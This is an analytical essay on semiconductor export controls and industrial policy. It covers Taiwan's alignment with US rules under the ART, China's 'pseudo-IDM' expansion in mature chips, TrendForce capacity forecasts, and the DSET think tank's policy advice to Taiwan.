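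*The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* (Yee, 2026) examines what alignment requires, which is not obvious. On a strict reading, Taiwan would adopt the same lists, product thresholds and foreign-product rule as the United States. A looser reading would let it choose its own methods as long as restricted chips did not reach China. Taiwanese officials seem to prefer the looser one. Kung said only that "some of our measures" would correspond to American ones, and one of Bloomberg's sources said in June that Taiwan had agreed to follow the American approach "directionally".

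Strict alignment would also be awkward because the US both loosens and tightens its controls. In 2026 BIS made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 to China and then tightened the rules on overseas data centres. If Taiwan copied the American thresholds, it would have to decide whether to follow each change, even when Washington relaxed a control that Taipei wanted to keep.

Washington also has ways to apply pressure outside the agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on data centres, warns that countries that tolerate evasion of the rule could face measures such as import restrictions and new licence requirements for advanced chips. Taiwan's Control Yuan had earlier warned, in its inquiry into the Shenzhen suppliers, that Taiwan could face retaliation if Washington thought it was helping China, because much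 of Taiwan's chip technology originally came from the United States.

Taiwan's leaders also worry about restricting their most important industry, which has made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest. Hsiao described the government's talks with business over the 2025 listings as "very challenging". A lack of legal authority is probably not the main obstacle, since CSIS found that US allies can generally introduce some chip controls of their own.

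Weak compliance has costs too. On 4 December 2026, Nvidia disclosed that it was re-evaluating whether some shipments in Taiwan complied with American rules. It also said that its board was investigating possible export control violations. Taiwan's main stock index fell 5.1 per cent on the next trading day. Other factors may have caused the fall, but investors had reason to worry about violations of existing rules, whether or not Taiwan added new ones.

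China could also retaliate. After Taiwan listed Huawei, China's foreign ministry accused Taiwan's ruling party of "kneeling" to the United States. The Institute for the Study of War, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that in August 2026 Chinese customs was holding up germanium and quartz materials bound for Taiwan, delaying makers of chip equipment by months. The account does not link the delays to Taiwan's export controls, but it shows that Taiwan is vulnerable to disruptions in the supply of these materials from China.

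Other US partners have had similar trouble. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says American pressure over a rule on the affiliates of listed companies contributed to the Dutch government's intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda facilities in Mexico. CSIS suggests that foreign governments may be more wary of controls imposed on them by US legislation than of negotiated ones. Taiwan negotiated the ART, but did so while facing American tariffs.

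Some of the debate is about whether Taiwan should use export controls for its own diplomatic ends. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa during a dispute over the location of its de facto embassy there, but reversed the decision two days later. Foreign minister Lin Chia-lung then said that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors but would have to respond if others harmed its interests. Using controls this way is attractive because Taiwan has few formal diplomatic relations and makes chips that almost every country needs. But using them in a dispute over an office makes it harder to persuade companies and trading partners that the controls exist for security.

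Wang wants Taiwan to do more than comply with American rules, and she bases her case on its expertise rather than its leverage. She argues that Taiwan's central place in the supply chain gives it practical knowledge of the bottlenecks in export controls, which it could use to improve its own policy and international cooperation. A selective review of the American list would be a modest start. Her overlap figures cannot show whether Taiwan already leads anywhere, because they start from the American list and so leave out companies that only Taiwan restricts. A better test would be to count the Chinese companies that Taipei listed before Washington did.

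## Market analysis of China's chip expansion, and DSET's advice to Taiwan

In 2025 DSET published two studies of China's growing output of mature chips, which go into cars, appliances, power equipment and weapons. *The Great Siege* (April), by Chang, Hung-Ta Lin and colleagues, describes a comprehensive Chinese strategy to dominate the market. *Let a Hundred Flowers Blossom* (July), by Ming-yen Ho, a doctoral candidate at Berkeley and non-resident fellow at DSET, puts more weight on rivalry among China's local governments.

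Chang drew on both in a November 2025 essay in Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang's *Semiconductors* (2025), a collection from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne. He warns of a "second China shock". The first was the surge of cheap Chinese goods after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The second, in his view, consists of more sophisticated products such as electric vehicles, batteries, solar panels and chips.

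### The pseudo-IDM model

An integrated device manufacturer (IDM), such as Intel, designs, makes and packages its own chips. DSET argues that China achieves similar coordination among separate companies by backing a "national champion" at each stage of production. It calls this the pseudo-IDM model. In outline, it works like this:

1. Subsidy: The central government puts money into the industry. Its "Big Fund" has invested more than CNY 686 billion (about €87.5 billion) since 2014, according to MERICS's *Semiconductors*, a profile by a German institute that studies China.
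2. Local finance: Cities and provinces add their own money, usually by buying shares in companies. Hefei backed the foundry Nexchip, for example, and Wuhan backed YMTC. Chang, citing Ho's report, writes that local governments are the main source of capital for Chinese chip companies.
3. Guaranteed demand: The state also supports industries that use many mature chips, such as electric vehicles, displays and telecoms equipment, and requires some publicly funded projects to buy Chinese chips.
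4. Low prices: With cheap capital and assured customers, companies can expand even when they earn little, and they undercut foreign competitors.
5. Rivals' exit: Foreign companies lose sales, cut research and eventually leave the market, so buyers come to depend on Chinese suppliers.

Silicon carbide wafers are the standard example of the last two steps. Silicon carbide chips handle high voltages and heat better than ordinary silicon chips, so they suit electric cars. Jamestown Foundation's *Encircling the West* (2025), which cites *The Great Siege*, reports that a supplier in Guangzhou offered six-inch wafers for $500 when the international benchmark was $1,500. The American market leader, Wolfspeed, reported repeated losses and sold a plant, and its shares fell 96 per cent in three years.

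This is good evidence of a price war, but weaker evidence for the model as a whole. It compares one supplier's price with a benchmark, and does not separate the effect of Chinese prices from Wolfspeed's other problems, such as weak demand or debt. It also does not show the coordination between champions that gives the model its name. Subsidies are not the only source of low prices, either. Ho (2025), in *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, points out that manufacturers' costs fall as they gain experience.

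Some mature chips are harder to displace than others. *Thin Ice*, a 2024 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, explains that customers can switch suppliers of power chips fairly easily. Microcontrollers, the small processors that run a car's windows or a washing machine, come with their own software, and replacing them means redesigning part of the product. Silicon carbide is used in power chips, so that case comes from the part of the market where rivals are most likely to exit.

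DSET's papers also differ on how deliberate the expansion is. Ho calls it "misguided" to see it as a plan by Beijing to flood world markets. Local officials advance by improving their local economies, so each city builds its own supply chain whether or not the country needs another. The central government has repeatedly warned against the resulting overcapacity. If a government negotiated capacity limits with Beijing, Beijing might therefore be unable to make Hefei or Shenzhen keep to them.

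Chang's essay reconciles the two accounts by putting them in sequence. Local rivalry first produced a few strong companies, and Beijing is now consolidating the industry around them. The third phase of the Big Fund gives local governments a much smaller role, and Beijing plans to merge hundreds of equipment and materials suppliers into about a dozen. These are signs of Beijing's intentions, but the consolidation is far from complete. In June 2026 the Guangzhou foundry CanSemi was seeking new capital even though its chips sold for less than they cost to make, as Sherri Wang (2026) reported in *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push*.

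### Will China have 47 per cent of mature capacity?

DSET's most quoted figures, from TrendForce, show China's share of mature capacity rising from 34 to 47 per cent by 2027 while Taiwan's falls from 43 to 36 per cent, which would make China the largest producer. DSET's Chang dated the 34 per cent to 2023 in remarks to the Taipei Times, but his colleague Chiang dates it to 2024 in his chapter in Chen and Swanström. The year 2023 is more likely, because SIA (2025), a paper from the American chip industry's trade association, puts China at 3.0 million of the 8.5 million wafers a month that the world's mature plants could process that year, or about 35 per cent.

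TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 twice in less than two years. TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023) gives the first version, and Rhodium cites the second.

| When the forecast was current | China, start | China, 2027 | Taiwan, start | Taiwan, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 29% | 33% | 49% | 42% |
| 2024 | not given | 39% | not given | not given |
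| Early 2025 (DSET's version) | 34% | 47% | 43% | 36% |

The 39 and 47 per cent forecasts therefore differ mainly because TrendForce made them at different times. But the starting figure also changed. If both starting figures are for 2023, TrendForce must have recounted existing plants or changed what it counted. The last forecast for China is 14 percentage points higher than the first, with five points coming from the higher starting figure and nine from faster expected growth.

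Taiwan's expected loss is seven points in both forecasts. Countries other than China and Taiwan gain a combined three points in the 2023 forecast but lose six in the later one. The revision is therefore worse news for American, European, Japanese and Korean producers than for Taiwan, although DSET presents the figures mainly as a threat to Taiwan's lead.

The 47 per cent is also hard to reconcile with another figure in *The Great Siege*, that Chinese firms may account for nearly half of the world's new mature capacity within a decade. If China starts at 34 per cent and builds a share *s* of all additions while world capacity grows by a proportion *g*, its new share is (0.34 + *sg*) / (1 + *g*). If *s* is one half, world capacity would have to grow to more than five times its present size before China reached 47 per cent. If *s* is 70 per cent, it would still have to grow by 57 per cent. According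 to SIA, world capacity grew by about 42 per cent in the eight years to 2023.

The two figures probably measure different things. TrendForce's related release, *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023), covers only foundries, which leaves out companies such as Texas Instruments and Infineon that make many of their own mature chips. If the 47 per cent also covers only foundries, it does not support the suggestion in DSET's phrase "mature chip market" that China will make nearly half of the world's mature chips. China's share would also rise if plants closed elsewhere, even if China built no new ones.

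Data from 2026 support the forecast's direction but not yet its size. In May TrendForce reported that Chinese foundries accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the expansion in mature capacity on 12-inch wafers, the larger of the two main sizes. It expected world capacity on 8-inch wafers to keep shrinking until mid-2027. Chinese firms will have only about 22 per cent of 8-inch capacity in 2026, according to an industry forecast in 快科技's *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席！日媒感叹：成熟芯片赛道被中企卷翻了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Nikkei report.

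Chinese foundries have also been overtaking Taiwanese ones in sales. Nexchip passed Taiwan's Vanguard in the first quarter to become the world's eighth-largest foundry, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nexchip breaks into foundry top eight after AI demand lifts market* (2026). In the second quarter, SMIC had 5.4 per cent of foundry revenue, compared with 3.9 per cent for Taiwan's UMC and 72.5 per cent for TSMC, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026). But revenue is a poor guide to capacity, because an advanced wafer sells for far more than a mature one.

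The price collapse that the pseudo-IDM model predicts did not happen in 2026. AI servers need power chips and other mature components, and this demand has tightened supply. TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) forecasts that mature-chip prices will keep rising in 2027. The headline of Chen and Chen's *Second-tier foundries' repair rally lifts margins back to 30%* (2026) also suggests that China's competitors are recovering. TSMC and Samsung are cutting 8-inch production to concentrate on more profitable work, and Chinese foundries are taking over many of the orders. China can therefore gain share without driving competitors out. If AI demand weakened, the new Chinese plants would remain, and the price war could resume.

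### Do export controls slow China?

Chiang argues in *Restraining China's Chip Rise, Partnering with Taiwan for Global Stability* (China Observers, 2025) that American controls work on advanced chips but hardly affect mature ones. To support the first claim, he notes that China had only 6 per cent of the world's advanced capacity in 2023 and that TrendForce expected that share to reach 8 per cent by 2027. He also cites SMIC's yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work, which was about a third of TSMC's.

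SMIC's yield is low because export controls prevent it from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. It has to build up those patterns with several exposures on older machines, and each additional exposure can introduce defects. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips this way, but at a much higher cost.

Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion, though it does not include a newer yield figure. Jingyue Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, writes that Chinese foundries spent the first half of the year running at full capacity, raising prices and making money on mature chips. They had not closed the gap in lithography, high-end measuring equipment or the most advanced processes. TSMC began to earn revenue from 2-nanometre chips in the second quarter. SMIC's sales grew by 20 per cent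 in the same quarter, but 金融界 attributes this to components for PCs and servers and to a memory shortage, not to advanced processors.

Chiang says controls have little effect on mature chips because making them does not depend heavily on American technology. This is only part of the explanation. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are still among the world's largest makers of chip equipment, and Washington could restrict more of their sales to mature-chip plants but has mostly chosen not to. Rhodium calls export controls a "messier option" for mature chips because the older lithography machines used to make them can also make 7-nanometre chips, and allies already resist the existing rules.

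The export controls may have added to the problem DSET describes, because they left Chinese companies freest to expand in mature chips. He Pengyu, a Peking University scholar whose work the Jamestown Foundation discusses, sees that as an opportunity for China to gain leverage over the United States.

Critics go further and argue that controls delay China but speed up its self-sufficiency. A Chinese company that cannot buy a foreign product has a strong reason to develop a local one, and its customers have a reason to try it. One Chinese commentator calls this "short-term pressure, long-term acceleration", according to Duchâtel and colleagues. American Affairs, a US policy journal, has declared the American "choke point" strategy "shown to have failed".

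The best evidence for this view is the growth of China's chip toolmakers. Three Chinese companies were among the world's 20 largest in 2025, up from one in 2022, according to a Nikkei Asia report carried by cnyes, a Taiwanese financial site. Naura rose from eighth to fifth. But sales rankings do not show how much of this growth the controls caused. China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in its 2015 plan, *Made in China 2025*, years before the main American controls, and has funded it heavily since. Chips are the only one of the plan's ten priority industries where China missed its targets.

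Relaxing controls has not restored China's dependence. Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again in July 2025, and that November Beijing reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. If China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did, the controls add little to its motivation and still deny it the best tools. This is a reason to keep controls on advanced chips, where they have visibly delayed China, but it does not show how long the delay will last.

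In The Diplomat, Chiang replies to the critics that Taiwan exports engineering skill as well as chips. A ban on chips creates demand for Chinese substitutes, but Taiwanese engineers help Chinese companies design them, so stopping that help should slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. Chiang answers the critics only on know-how, and the Bitmain case did not establish how much of it China gained.

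### The advice and its costs

Chiang wants control lists to include materials and components such as laser light sources and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that allow lithography machines to print patterns on wafers. Ho likewise told the Taipei Times that precise controls on raw materials for mature chips would be crucial. If these materials are choke points, mature production is easier to restrict than Chiang's general argument implies. But Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresists, so Japan would lose the sales and face much of any Chinese retaliation. Taiwan therefore risks little by recommending the controls, but it would need Japan's help to carry them out.

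A second proposal is to track where Chinese chips are in use and phase them out of surveillance and defence systems. This is the most practical part of the advice, because a government can set rules for its own purchases without an international agreement. The United States has already passed a law barring its agencies from buying Chinese-sourced chips starting in 2027, according to Rhodium. But it is hard to know which chips are inside a finished product. A Taiwanese legislator alleged that two local bus operators were running 82 buses with Chinese chips, and the operators planned to demand replacements from the manufacturer, the Taipei Times reported.

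Ho makes the most ambitious proposal, a trade agreement for the chip industry alone between the United States, Europe, Taiwan, South Korea and others. They would set common tariffs and limits on outbound investment, trade freely with one another, and coordinate their capacity and work on specialised processes. Coordination would keep them from all building the same kind of plant and competing for too few customers.

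To Duchâtel, who introduced the Institut Montaigne collection, this kind of joint action seemed "out of reach" in late 2025. Companies that agree on how much to produce may also break competition law unless governments exempt them. Buyers would bear much of the cost, and a plan designed for a glut could do harm in a shortage like the one in 2026. Rhodium also notes that a tariff on Chinese chips themselves misses most of them, because they enter the United States inside other goods. A tariff on the finished goods would cover these chips but raise the price of cars and electronics.

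DSET opposes American tariffs on Taiwan. In July 2025 the Trump administration was threatening a 32 per cent duty on Taiwanese goods and a separate tariff on chips. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government think tank urges US cooperation on semiconductors* (2025) reports Chang's argument that these would do little to contain China and that Washington should deepen cooperation with Taiwan instead. Wanting tariffs on a rival and free trade with allies is consistent. It would also suit Taiwan's chip industry, since a barrier to Chinese mature chips would send orders to the foundries best placed to replace them, many of which are Taiwanese.

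The advice also matches government policy. President Lai Ching-te promotes a "non-red" supply chain, meaning one without China, and a Taipei Times editorial noted how closely DSET's recommendations fit it. These commercial and political interests don't make the advice wrong, but they are a reason to ask for evidence from buyers, who would pay for a supply chain without China and whose costs DSET's public case mostly leaves out.

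### Enforcer and supplier

Chiang's chapter in Chen and Swanström describes two roles for Taiwan in competition with China. Taiwan enforces American-led export controls and offers the world an alternative to Chinese chips. He thinks the first role supports the second, because allies will rely on Taiwan only if they trust its controls. Taiwan should therefore reform its own rules before asking others to exclude Chinese suppliers.

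The roles of enforcer and supplier fit together well for TSMC, which can afford to turn customers away, but less well for Taiwan's mature-node foundries and the companies that build and supply chip plants. Enforcing export controls means refusing some Chinese business, while a supplier of cheap chips needs full factories to keep its costs down. Better controls may win trust in Washington, but they do not make Taiwanese power chips as cheap as Chinese ones.

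Allies also want Taiwan to be a dependable source of chips, but they want to depend on it less by having factories at home. TSMC has committed $165 billion to the United States. Some critics see overseas plants as a threat to Taiwan's industry, but Chiang welcomes them because they bring Taiwanese companies closer to customers and to American and European talent. He expects more than 80 per cent of TSMC's capacity still to be in Taiwan in 2035. That forecast is reassuring about advanced chips, but it has little bearing on smaller foundries, which have less money to build abroad and face Chinese competition wherever they build.

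Part of the market is splitting without a new agreement. TrendForce describes supply chains dividing into "Out of China" and "Back to China", as foreign customers look for suppliers elsewhere and Chinese customers bring orders home. Taiwan's mature foundries stand to gain from the first shift and lose from the second. AI is also opening a market where the lowest price matters less. Advanced processors now sit on silicon layers that mature plants can make, and *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging* (Liang, 2026) describes these layers as a large and fast-growing source of demand. Making them is close to the specialised work that Ho wants allies to develop together, and foundries have a commercial reason to pursue it whether or not governments agree on tariffs.
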